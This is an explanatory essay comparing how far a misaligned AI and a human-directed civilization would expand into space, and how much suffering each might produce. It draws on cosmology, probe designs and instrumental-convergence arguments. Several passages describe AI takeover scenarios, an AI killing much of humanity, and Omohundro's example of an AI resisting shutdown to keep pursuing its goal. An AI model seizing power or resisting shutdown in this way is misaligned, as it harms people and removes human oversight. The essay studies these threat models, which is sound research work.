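# How far a misaligned AI and a human-directed civilization would expand into space, and what that means for total suffering

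## The two futures and the quantities being compared

Intelligence that began on Earth may one day spread to other stars and galaxies. Writers on the long-term future usually imagine either that people direct this spread, with the help of AI that does what they want, or that an AI takes control and pursues goals nobody meant to give it. Either party could take planets apart and build computers around stars, and some of the programs on those computers might be minds that suffer. The total suffering in each future depends on how many computers there are and how bad conditions are inside them.

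### The two controllers

A *misaligned AI* is an AI that has taken control of the future and pursues goals its makers did not intend. Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, describes AIs that go egregiously against their developer's intentions, answer to no other group of humans, and seize effectively all power. The definition excludes power that AIs buy from humans in deals the AIs then mostly honor. The term "misaligned AI" also covers many systems that take over together.

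A *human-directed civilization* is a future in which humans, or successors they have chosen, decide what happens and AI carries out their wishes. The humans need not be kind, so a future ruled by a dictator with an obedient AI also counts. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* warns that progress in alignment (getting AI to do what its designers want) could give malevolent people that kind of power.

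The humans' AI could design the same probes and computers as a misaligned AI, so both controllers could eventually use the same technology. They differ in what they want and how soon they start. A human civilization might deliberate for centuries before setting out, or decide to leave most of space untouched.

Delaying expansion into space would lose only a tiny fraction of the resources a civilization could eventually reach. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) notes that galaxies last for billions of years, and estimates that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. This implies that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the total, or less. Greenblatt similarly guesses that a pause of about a month would lose well under a billionth of the eventual resources. Whether a civilization expands at all, and whether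 it stops early, therefore matters much more than how soon it starts.

The term "misaligned AI" includes very different systems. Most discussions imagine an AI whose goal has nothing to do with people. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) also consider an AI that has learned human values almost correctly but with one damaging flaw. They think such an AI could cause much more suffering than one with goals completely unlike human ones. Any single figure for "the misaligned AI" is therefore an average over both kinds.

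### Why a takeover need not leave the universe empty

An asteroid or a pandemic that killed everyone would leave nobody on Earth to launch a probe, but an AI takeover would leave the AI. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", in which the AI systems would probably build their own civilization, which could go on to settle space. Barnett, who favors faster AI development, concludes that a takeover would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive but not an astronomical one. Whether that follows depends on how one values the AI's civilization, and someone who cares mainly about suffering would worry most about that civilization replacing ours.

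Humans might survive an AI takeover. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive in expectation, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. Industrial growth contributes the most to that 25 percent, around 15 points, because an AI with no motive to spare people might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere in the first stage of its expansion. Keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of long-run resources, so even a faint concern for them could be enough. A reader who replied to Greenblatt's post put the chance of that much concern at 10 to 15 percent at most. This disagreement hardly matters for total suffering across galaxies, because an AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for humans could still use the rest as it liked.

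Ordinary extinction, as in the asteroid case, rules out expansion by humans or by anything humans built, but the region may not stay empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, point out that another animal species might build a civilization after humans are gone, or extraterrestrials might settle the region instead.

### Suffering-focused views and s-risks

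A *suffering-focused view* gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. Gloor (2016), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics*, uses the term for a range of views and notes that most are pluralistic, meaning they also value other things. One intuition behind these views is that helping people who are badly off is more pressing than creating new happy people. Another is that no amount of pleasure makes up for torture.

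In the weak form, suffering counts for more than happiness. Someone who holds this view picks an exchange rate, k, and values a future at its happiness minus k times its suffering. A future with fifty units of happiness for every unit of suffering is worse than nothing if k is 100, but very good if k is 1, as it is for a classical utilitarian. Althaus and Gloor (2016) conclude in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that making human survival more likely is good, by one's own values, only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is greater than one's exchange rate.

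The strong form holds that no amount of happiness outweighs extreme suffering. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) gives a precise version, in which there is some level of lifetime misery so deep that adding even one life at that level makes a population worse, however many excellent lives are added with it.

Mogensen derives this from two premises that many people find plausible:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
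2. For any number of good lives, there is some number of slightly bad lives that would outweigh them.

The derivation also assumes that any two populations can be ranked, that the rankings are transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it. Together with the first premise, these assumptions imply that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than some crowd of them, then by repeated addition many tortured lives would be no worse than a bigger crowd, which contradicts the first premise. Since some crowd of slightly bad lives is enough to outweigh any number of good lives, one tortured life is too. Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion, and considers its apparent support for human extinction its greatest drawback.

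The size of a future matters differently under the two forms. Under the weak form, making a future ten times bigger with the same mix of experiences makes a good future ten times better or a bad one ten times worse. Under the strong form, happiness never offsets extreme suffering, so the first thing to compare between two futures is how much extreme suffering each contains.

An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth, a definition close to Sotala and Gloor's wording. Althaus and Gloor define it as a risk of suffering that is significant compared with the amount one should expect in the future anyway. Neither definition requires suffering to predominate. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals into which some event brings 10²⁵ unhappy ones. This still counts as an s-risk, although there is only one unhappy being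 for every ten billion happy ones.

### How scale multiplies suffering

The usual estimate of how many minds one star could support goes back to Bostrom. A planet-sized computer running on a star's resources might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so one star could support 10²⁵ human minds at once. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars, enough for 10³⁸ minds. The reachable universe (the galaxies that a probe launched from Earth could still reach, given its speed and the expansion of space) is far larger.

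Bostrom assumed that the lives he counted would be worth living, because a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably also arrange minimally decent conditions.

Sotala and Gloor accept the numbers but question the assumption that a civilization able to provide decent conditions will provide them. They cite the 795 million people who go hungry while a third of all food is wasted, and the 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012, many of them from factory farms. If even a small fraction of the minds in a settled universe lived in hellish circumstances, they argue, the suffering would vastly exceed all the suffering in Earth's history so far. One in a billion of the minds around a single star would be 10¹⁶ minds, more than a million times the present human population.

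Althaus and Gloor argue that space colonization, whether by humans or by misaligned AI, could multiply total suffering by a huge factor if things do not go well enough. Tomasik had already judged in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that colonization would be more likely to increase suffering than reduce it, even if guided by human values. Part of the reason, which Tomasik gives in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, is that more computing power would allow someone to produce more suffering.

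This argument is about what a small fraction would amount to, and it gives no evidence that the fraction is above zero. DiGiovanni concedes that philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer at all. If they could not, filling a galaxy with computers would not add any digital suffering.

### Expected suffering as a product of four factors

For a given controller, the whole argument fits on one line:

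expected suffering = p × R × c × f

The *expansion probability*, p, is the chance that the controller settles space on a large scale. It depends mostly on the controller's motives, which the sections on whether each controller would expand to the limit discuss. The section after those covers present AI systems and space programs, which offer some weak evidence about p.

*Reach*, R, is the amount of matter and energy the controller captures if it expands. Physics sets an upper limit on R, which the next section gives as a number of galaxies. Whether either controller would reach that limit again depends on its motives.

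The *conversion rate*, c, is the share of captured resources that the controller turns into computation. The sections on motives discuss it too. Bostrom supposes ten billion biological humans around each star, as a conservative alternative to simulated minds. The brains around one star would perform about 10²⁷ operations per second, out of a possible 10⁴². Two civilizations with the same stars could therefore differ in computation by a factor of 10¹⁵.

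The *suffering fraction*, f, is the amount of suffering per unit of computation, counting its intensity and duration. Some of this suffering may come from *suffering subroutines*, which are parts of a larger computation that themselves suffer. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI indifferent to suffering might build worker programs that feel pain, if pain were the most efficient way to steer them. They suggest the result could be vastly worse than in an advanced human civilization, where people have some interest in one another's welfare. DiGiovanni also sees a danger on the human side, because an AI with human values might be especially inclined to spread sentient life without removing the suffering from it. The section on itemized guesses covers f, including Tomasik's numerical scores.

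The formula fits suffering inside computers best. One can stretch it to include wildlife that settlers carry to other planets by counting animal brains as computation. It does not cover creatures that already live elsewhere in space and suffer with nobody to help them.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong result, because the factors may be correlated. For example, the AIs that expand furthest could also convert the most matter into computers. The product is still exact if each factor is averaged only over what the earlier factors include: R over the futures with expansion, c over the resources captured in those futures, and f over the computation that actually runs.

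Dividing the AI's total by the humans' total gives the comparison between the two futures, and the division can go factor by factor:

AI total ÷ human total = (ratio of p) × (ratio of R) × (ratio of c) × (ratio of f)

We can compare the two futures by estimating how many times more suffering one controller would produce than the other, without knowing how much a galaxy-sized computer would contain. The published models, covered in their own section, combine several of these relative factors with the chance that each controller ends up in charge.

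Here is an example with invented numbers, where R is a share of the reachable universe and f is in arbitrary units.

| Factor | Misaligned AI | Human-directed civilization | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of expanding | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| R, reach | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| c, conversion rate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| f, suffering fraction | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Expected suffering | 0.4 | 0.08 | 5 |

The AI's future contains a quarter as much suffering per unit of computation as the human one, but five times as much in total. If the humans also turn half of what they capture into computers, the two totals become equal. If they then expand to the whole reachable universe as well, the human future contains twice as much suffering as the AI's, even though the suffering per unit of computation hasn't changed in either future. The section on why suffering-focused estimates depend on the scale of expansion repeats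 this calculation with less arbitrary inputs.

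## How much of the universe physics lets anyone reach

The expansion of space sets the same limit on how far a misaligned AI or a human-directed civilization could travel from Earth. In 1998 two teams of astronomers discovered that this expansion is speeding up, and cosmologists call the unknown cause dark energy. If this acceleration continues, most galaxies are already beyond the reach of any ship from Earth.

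### Why most galaxies are out of reach

Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor, a(t), which equals 1 today and will equal 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. A ray of light crosses one light-year of space each year. Once the scale factor is 2, that light-year gets the ray only half a light-year farther on a map drawn at today's scale. Cosmologists call distances on such a map comoving distances, and the farthest a ray leaving Earth now can ever get is

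farthest comoving distance = ∫ dt ÷ a(t), from today to the infinite future

with time in years and distance in light-years. In the standard model of cosmology the density of dark energy never changes, and the scale factor ends up doubling every 12 billion years or so. The yearly contributions then shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite distance even over infinite time. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years and calls everything inside it the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe.

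Telescopes show many galaxies that no ship can reach, because the light we see left them billions of years ago. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already out of reach, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

The number of reachable galaxies also falls over time. The Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies in the Local Group will stay within reach of each other because gravity holds them together. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years the gap to the next group will be too wide for even light to cross, so a civilization that had not left the Local Group by then could reach only those 55 galaxies.

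A ship traveling at a steady fraction of light speed could go only that fraction of the distance light could, and the volume it could reach shrinks with the cube of its speed. At 10 percent of light speed, a civilization could reach a thousandth as much matter as at light speed. Below about 0.2 percent, it might never escape the Milky Way.

### A launch powered by six hours of sunlight

These limits matter little unless someone can build the ships. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) designed a program for launching ships to every reachable galaxy, to find out how hard this would be for a civilization slightly more advanced than ours. They assume that people will eventually copy anything nature does, such as self-reproduction, and that machines can do any task people can.

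The program starts on Mercury, with one square kilometer of solar panels. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw material into space, where factories turn about half of it into mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun. The new collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Even if each batch takes five years to process, the growth is exponential, and the machines use up the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors that captures much of the Sun's light. Less favorable assumptions would add a few more doublings.

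The cargo is a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and other equipment from the rock it lands on. Armstrong and Sandberg take an upper limit of 500 tons for its mass from a cautious design published in 1980, but their main case uses 30 grams. They point out that an acorn can weigh one gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. Data adds almost nothing to the mass, since a gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could hold all the world's data and brain scans of the British population.

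Electromagnetic guns in space would do the launching, at an assumed efficiency of 50 percent, so the probe needs no fuel to speed up. It does need fuel to stop. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

change in speed ÷ speed of light = tanh(u × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass))

The engine's efficiency, u, is about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. The starting mass grows exponentially as u falls, so a probe's practical top speed depends largely on its engine. To bring a 30-gram replicator to a stop from 80 percent of light speed, a fusion rocket needs a starting mass of nearly 14 tons. From 99 percent, it would need more than a billion tons, while an antimatter rocket would need about 3 kilograms. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair fission with 50 percent of light speed, fusion with 80 percent and antimatter with 99 percent.

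Some probes will hit dust on the way. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram strikes with the energy of a hand grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive rises exponentially with the distance, the probe's cross-section and the density of dangerous grains. At that speed, the most distant galaxies need about 31 probes each, rounded up to 40. Two per galaxy are enough at the lower speeds.

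The fusion version needs the most energy. It sends 1.52 billion probes of 15 tons each, with a combined energy of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules per second. If the swarm turns a third of that into usable power and the guns lose half of what they receive, the launch takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours. The antimatter version needs less than two and a half hours of sunlight to reach more than five times as many galaxies, because its braking rockets are so light. With 500-ton replicators, the launches would take between 754 and 11,400 years, depending on the engine, which is still very short by cosmic standards.

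On arrival, each replicator would build a swarm around its new star and send probes to the other stars of that galaxy. Two or three generations of copying would be enough to settle every star within reach.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. They warn that getting beyond the Local Group would be hard if there were ten times as many large dust grains. By their formula, reaching each of the most distant galaxies would then take some 700 trillion probes instead of 31. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) adds that at about 87 percent of light speed, the thin hydrogen gas between the stars of our galaxy would hit a probe with 46 kilowatts of radiation per square meter. A thick shield could handle that, but the heating grows quickly at higher speeds. An assumed speed of 99 percent of light speed is therefore optimistic, while 50 percent leaves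 more room for error.

### What a difference in speed is worth

The table shows how many galaxies a civilization could reach at each speed. The single-launch column comes from Armstrong and Sandberg. The last column scales their counts up to the distances Sandberg gives for probes that repeatedly stop to refuel and then accelerate again.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Distance after one launch (billion light-years) | Galaxies after one launch | Galaxies with frequent refueling |
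|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 0.8 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 3.2 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 6.1 billion |

Suppose a misaligned AI launches at 99 percent of light speed and a human-directed civilization at 50 percent. With a single launch, the AI gets 3.3 times as far and reaches about 36 times as many galaxies. If the two futures were otherwise the same, the AI's would contain 36 times as much suffering. Its total would still be higher if its computers contained only a thirtieth as much suffering per unit of computation as the humans' computers.

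Most of that gap closes if the probes can refuel. The expansion of space slows a coasting probe, much as it stretches light to longer wavelengths, and this takes away nearly half of the possible range of a probe launched at half of light speed. Sandberg finds that one stop every billion years lets such a probe travel 86 percent farther, almost as far as one launched once at 80 percent. With frequent stops, the advantage of an AI traveling at 99 percent falls from a factor of 36 to about 8 over humans traveling at 50 percent, and from 5.4 to 1.9 over humans traveling at 80 percent.

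There is also no obvious reason for the speeds to differ, since both controllers could eventually use the same technology. Humans might want to send living people, who weigh far more than 30 grams, but a heavier cargo mainly makes the launch take longer, and a civilization that can store minds as data wouldn't need to send bodies. A large gap would more likely come from choice, for example if one side set off before its technology was mature and never sent faster probes.

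An object launched at a very low speed can reach far fewer galaxies. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) puts the range of an object launched once at 10 percent of light speed at 260 million parsecs, or about 850 million light-years. At Armstrong and Sandberg's density of galaxies, roughly a million galaxies lie within that range, one four-thousandth of the number reachable from a launch at 99 percent of light speed.

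The ratios in these comparisons are more reliable than the counts. Ord uses a newer estimate of the number of galaxies per unit of volume, which is more than twice the estimate behind the table. This explains much of the difference between Ord's total of 20 billion galaxies and the table's 4 to 6 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg's printed inputs also give counts about a tenth lower than those they report. Neither discrepancy affects how many times more galaxies one controller reaches than another.

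### What a delay costs

Each year the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light-year, and around three galaxies become permanently unreachable. Those galaxies contain a vast number of stars, but they are only about one part in five billion of the galaxies within reach.

If the AI launches at once and the humans wait 10,000 years, then by Ord's yearly rate the humans lose around 30,000 galaxies, or 0.0002 percent of what they could have reached. The loss grows to about 0.02 percent after a million years, 2 percent after 100 million, and about 20 percent after a billion. These percentages are nearly the same for any steady travel speed above 2 percent of light speed.

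A small gain in speed makes up for a long wait. Reach grows with the cube of speed, so a civilization that spent a million years making its ships 0.006 percent faster would reach as many galaxies as if it had launched immediately. A controller would have to wait about 20 billion years to lose as much as the humans in the first comparison lose by launching at 50 percent of light speed instead of 99 percent. A human-directed civilization could therefore deliberate for longer than our species has existed and lose almost none of the galaxies it could reach.

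Leaving first also doesn't guarantee arriving first. Sandberg works through a race between two groups from the same solar system to a target 200 light-years away. The richer group has 80 percent of the system's resources, leaves immediately at 83 percent of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group could reach only 55 percent of light speed and would arrive after 361 years if it launched directly. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their energy for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. The richer group could do the same and arrive first.

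### Losing touch with distant settlements

A single controller may be unable to stay in charge of everything it reaches, because distances can grow too large for messages as well as for ships. Olson works out this limit in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), starting from the maximum distance light can travel from now on. A ship traveling at a fraction v of light speed to a galaxy at distance D uses up D ÷ v of that maximum, because the trip takes longer than it would for light. Each later message between the settlement and home uses up another D.

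At 99 percent of light speed, ships can travel almost the whole 16.5 billion light-years, but a settlement can send a message home only if it lies within about half that distance. That inner region holds about 13 percent of the total volume, so messages from the other 87 percent could never reach home. At 50 percent of light speed, the same would be true of about 70 percent of the settled volume.

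So a controller has to build its goals into the probes before they leave. Armstrong and Sandberg think this would work fairly well, because goals have little opportunity to drift over two or three generations of replicators. Ord is less sure that values would stay fixed over billions of years, and suggests that a civilization whose values had changed enough might count as a new one. If goals drift, the labels "misaligned AI" and "human-directed" describe the first settlements better than the last, and the two futures may grow more alike.

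### If dark energy is changing

All these figures assume that the density of dark energy stays constant, and recent observations cast doubt on that. *Challenges to the cosmological constant model* (Avila, Mena-Fernández and Vincenzi, 2025) describes results from the Dark Energy Survey, which mapped a large part of the southern sky. Combined with measurements of the oldest light in the universe, the survey's data fit changing dark energy better than constant dark energy at 3.2 sigma, below the 5 sigma physicists usually require to claim a discovery. Better calibration of the supernova data later lowered the significance to between 2.5 and 3 sigma.

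The doubts remained in late 2026. In September, Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) reported that a catalog of almost 3,000 exploding stars also pointed to dark energy that changes over time. The survey's final results, published in November, do not quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). A team in Seoul had gone further in 2025 and suggested that the expansion is not accelerating at all, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls that claim a false alarm.

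How much of the universe anyone can reach depends on w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. If dark energy's density stays constant, w is exactly −1. Ord explains that any fixed value between −1 and −1/3 leaves a finite number of reachable galaxies. If w rises above −1/3 and stays there, the expansion stops accelerating, and a traveler with enough time could reach any galaxy. If w is below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms.

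In the survey's best fit, w is about −0.67 today and rising. If the fitted line is extended into the future, w passes −1/3 when the universe is about 25 percent larger than now, but Avila and colleagues warn against trusting the formula that far. Tasinato (2026), in *Relaxation Dark Energy*, fits similar data with a different curve, on which the acceleration also ends and no permanent limit remains. In one version of that model, w does not pass −1/3 until the universe is about six times its present size. The data are not yet good enough to distinguish such futures. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, study another model, in which the data favor, at 93.8 percent, a future that may end with the universe collapsing.

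There is no good reason to replace the standard counts for now, though they could turn out to be far too low. Even then, a probe that coasts after a single launch would have a limited range. Its speed falls in inverse proportion to the scale factor, so the total comoving distance it travels is finite even in a universe whose expansion is slowing under gravity. Only probes that refuel would have no limit. Whether a controller stops to refuel could then affect its reach much more than the speed of its ships.

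### From captured matter to computation

To use a galaxy for computation, a civilization would have to collect its energy. Starlight is the easiest source, but stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light over their lifetimes. Matter spiraling into a black hole gives off 5.7 percent of its mass as light, Ord notes, so a civilization that could feed stars into black holes would get more than 50 times as much energy from the same galaxy. Most matter may be unusable, because about 98 percent of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread thinly between the galaxies.

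Temperature limits what a computer can do with the energy. By Landauer's principle, a basic result in the physics of information, erasing one bit takes at least

energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. Deep space is at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, which gives about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit. At that price the Sun's output would pay for some 10⁴⁹ erasures every second. Bostrom's planet-sized computer performs 10⁴² operations per second, so even allowing for many erasures per operation, it is probably far from the physical limit. Getting close to the limit would require enormous radiators to keep the machines that cold.

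Space cools as it expands, which lowers the energy needed to erase a bit of information. In 500 billion years the temperature of the background radiation will be about a trillionth of today's, so the same energy could erase a trillion times as many bits. After about 1.4 trillion years the temperature reaches a floor of around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by faint radiation that the accelerating expansion produces. A civilization that saved its energy until then could in theory erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it could today. It would have to compute extremely slowly, since each erasure warms the machine, and Ord cautions that it may be impossible to build hardware that works at such temperatures.

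Bennett, Hanson and Riedel disputed the idea in 2019, arguing that a computer does not have to dump its waste heat into the background radiation. The universe today is full of matter far from equilibrium, and a civilization could use it at any time to absorb the disorder from erased bits, one bit for one bit. Waiting for the universe to cool would not improve that ratio. If they are right, the factor of 10³⁰ mostly disappears.

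If they are wrong, waiting to use energy matters far more than reaching more galaxies. A controller that kept only the Local Group and waited could run vastly more computation than one that took four billion galaxies and spent their energy right away. The formula from the previous section accounts for this if c, the conversion rate, is the share of the largest possible computation that the controller carries out. The possible range of c is then far wider than any difference in speed or launch date. A future in which few galaxies are settled could therefore still contain the most suffering, trillions of years from now.

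### Rival civilizations

So far this section has considered only one obstacle, the expansion of space. Other civilizations may also be spreading, and whatever they take first is lost to Earth's descendants.

Olson developed much of the theory of expanding civilizations. In his 2015 model, civilizations appear at random at an average rate, spread in all directions at high speed until they meet, and convert the matter they capture into waste heat. Sandberg uses a similar model to ask how far a civilization should aim, and finds that the best targets are about as far away as the average distance between civilizations. There is little volume closer in, and another civilization will probably reach much more distant targets first. If civilizations are so rare that the average distance between them exceeds the range of their probes, rivals make no difference and the expansion of space sets the limit.

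The spacing between civilizations is very hard to estimate because astronomers have never seen another one. Armstrong and Sandberg reverse their calculation to count the galaxies from which probes could already have reached us. Probes that left two billion years ago at half of light speed could have come from 2.6 million galaxies, and probes that left five billion years ago at 99 percent of light speed could have come from 388 million. No probes seem to have arrived, which suggests that civilizations that send them are rare or good at hiding. An empty sky is weaker evidence about more distant civilizations, because one spreading at close to light speed travels just behind the light that would reveal it, and we would see almost nothing until it arrived.

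Hanson, Martin and colleagues tried to estimate the spacing between expanding civilizations in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), better known as the "grabby aliens" model. They assume that life must pass several very unlikely steps before it can build a civilization. If so, most civilizations should appear late, on planets around small stars that last for trillions of years, and it is odd that we are here so early. They explain this by arguing that expanding civilizations will fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers, so any civilization that evolves independently has to do so early. They fit the model to the number of hard steps in Earth's history, the date of our arrival and the absence of visible aliens.

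By their estimates, expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. We could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, or about 0.002 to 0.7 percent of the 4.13 billion in the table. The argument depends on humanity having appeared surprisingly early. If there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for longer than about 50 billion years, we are not unusually early, and the case for nearby rivals is much weaker.

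Rivals would also change how controllers compare on speed and delay. If a civilization from Earth and an equally old neighbor both travel at 99 percent of light speed, they meet halfway. If Earth's ships travel at only 50 percent, they meet a third of the way out, and Earth gets roughly a third of the territory it would have had at the higher speed. Delay would reduce Earth's territory more than it would without rivals, but still only slightly. If Earth's share would otherwise be 100,000 galaxies, a region about 400 million light-years in radius, waiting a million years would move the border inward by half a million light-years and lose about 0.4 percent of the volume.

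Other civilizations may take the galaxies that Earth's descendants leave alone. The replacement rate, r, is the share of those galaxies' resources that other civilizations would take, and the section on published models uses an estimate of 84 percent. If r is high, a human decision not to expand does much less to limit total computation in the universe, and the amount of suffering depends more on what those civilizations are like.

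### What the limit leaves open

None of these limits depends on the controller's goals. A misaligned AI and a human-directed civilization would face the same expansion of space, the same dust and the same neighbors, so based on physics alone, the ratio of their reach is 1. A full launch would also take so few resources that a small faction in either future might be able to carry one out.

A civilization can reach a galaxy without using it. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine one that wants nothing from other galaxies but fears what rebels or aliens might do with them. It sends "police probes" everywhere to keep others out but leaves the stars untouched. Such a civilization would reach as many galaxies as possible and convert almost none of their matter. An AI that wanted as much computation as possible could launch identical probes and turn the same galaxies into computers.

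## Would a misaligned AI expand to the limit?

An AI that controlled the solar system could launch probes to billions of galaxies, but it would need a reason to. Most people who expect it to expand rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals find many of the same things useful. For example, one can guess that a stranger would like more money without knowing whether they would spend it on rent, charity or gambling. Matter and energy would be similarly useful to an AI with mature technology, whatever its goals.

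### The argument from goals to galaxies

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) argues that advanced AIs of any design will have certain "drives" unless their builders explicitly counteract them. A talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess and fights anyone who tries to turn it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It also takes whatever space, time, energy and matter it can get, because these help with almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) quotes Bostrom's 2012 definition, under which a subgoal is convergent if achieving it raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations.

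Applied to space, the argument has four steps:

1. The AI has goals in the outside world and does whatever it expects to achieve them best.
2. More matter and energy would help it achieve almost any goal.
3. It will therefore try to get them, unless the costs or its other goals outweigh the benefit.
4. Once self-copying probes exist, each further star or galaxy costs almost nothing, so the benefit exceeds the cost all the way to the physical limit.

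Omohundro uses a result from economics to argue that a self-improving AI would be consistent and goal-directed. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every trip. Competitors exploit such inconsistencies, so a self-improving AI would find and remove its own. An agent without them acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single score, its utility function. Tarsney adopts this model but doubts that optimization always produces such agents.

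The usefulness of resources is easier to defend. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an AI that wants to prove theorems, which could spend money on research assistants or on computers to search for proofs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a limited version that holds as a matter of mathematics. If Π₁ is the set of plans open to the AI now, and Π₂ contains all of those plans plus some new ones, then

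best expected value in Π₂ ≥ best expected value in Π₁

because the AI can always ignore the new plans. The two sides may be equal, however, and the inequality assumes that the extra options are free. In practice, gathering resources takes time and can provoke resistance, so the paper concludes that capability alone does not make an AI accumulate them.

Expanding through space would take very little of the Sun's energy. The fusion launch in the previous section, which sends probes to 762 million galaxies, used six hours of the Sun's output. That is about one part in seven trillion of what the Sun will produce over the roughly five billion years it will continue to shine steadily. A patient AI could send a single probe and let its descendants power the remaining launches with energy from the stars they reach. After a takeover, there would also be few people left to resist.

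### Open-ended and satiable goals

A goal is *open-ended* if more resources always advance it further, roughly in proportion, and *satiable* if a limited amount of resources can meet it almost fully. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) draws a similar contrast between "maximize pleasure", which has no limits in time or space, and "have fun tonight", which has such limits.

The case for expansion is simplest when the AI's goal is open-ended. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can make about four billion times as many from four billion galaxies as from one. If it cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it would accept an enormous risk of losing the Milky Way for a fair chance at the rest.

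Diminishing returns would not be enough to keep an AI at home. Suppose an AI with x solar systems' worth of resources rates its success at

x ÷ (x + 1)

so that one solar system gives it half of what it could ever get. The Milky Way has roughly 100 billion stars, which would bring it to within one part in 100 billion of complete success. All the other galaxies together could add only that last sliver. The energy for the launch would cost it far less still, about 10⁻³⁵ on the same scale, because it already has more energy than it can usefully spend. If energy were the only cost, this AI would still expand to the limit.

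If expanding carried a one in 100 billion chance of ruining everything, that risk would cancel the entire gain from expanding. Whether an AI with a satiable goal expands therefore depends on very small dangers, and there are some in both expanding and not expanding.

The usual reason for a misaligned AI to expand is to guard against threats and errors. An AI that cared only about its home planet might still want distant resources to build defenses against aliens, or to stop a rival from gathering enough power to threaten it. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep building instruments to check that it had made 32. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, thinks almost any goal would lead an AI to colonize space, at least to build supercomputers and learn more. This includes sophisticated "wireheads", AIs that only want to press their own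 reward button, because they might worry about invaders or want to know whether physics allows more button presses before the stars burn out.

Tomasik makes an exception for some satisficers, AIs that stop searching once they find a plan that is good enough. Bostrom doubted that satisficing would keep an AI small, because the first plan with, say, a 95 percent chance of success might use cosmic resources. Tomasik replies that designers could make the AI consider simple plans first or penalize plans that use cosmic resources. Such an AI might kill everyone on Earth without expanding into space.

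Sending out probes is also dangerous for an AI, because it could not call back most of the settlements it founded near the limit of its reach. If their goals drifted, those settlements would become its rivals. Bales and colleagues mention a related argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib, that an AI may avoid improving itself because it cannot be sure of controlling its improved successors. A cautious AI might avoid launching self-copying probes for the same reason.

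A misaligned AI could also expand in a limited way. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a rational AI may find giant engineering projects wasteful, but that a small probe carrying archives, instruments and repair equipment is a backup that takes few resources. The AI could cap how often its probes copy themselves, or send probes that cannot copy themselves. An AI that expands to back itself up could therefore be likely to expand and still capture very little.

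### What the critics attack

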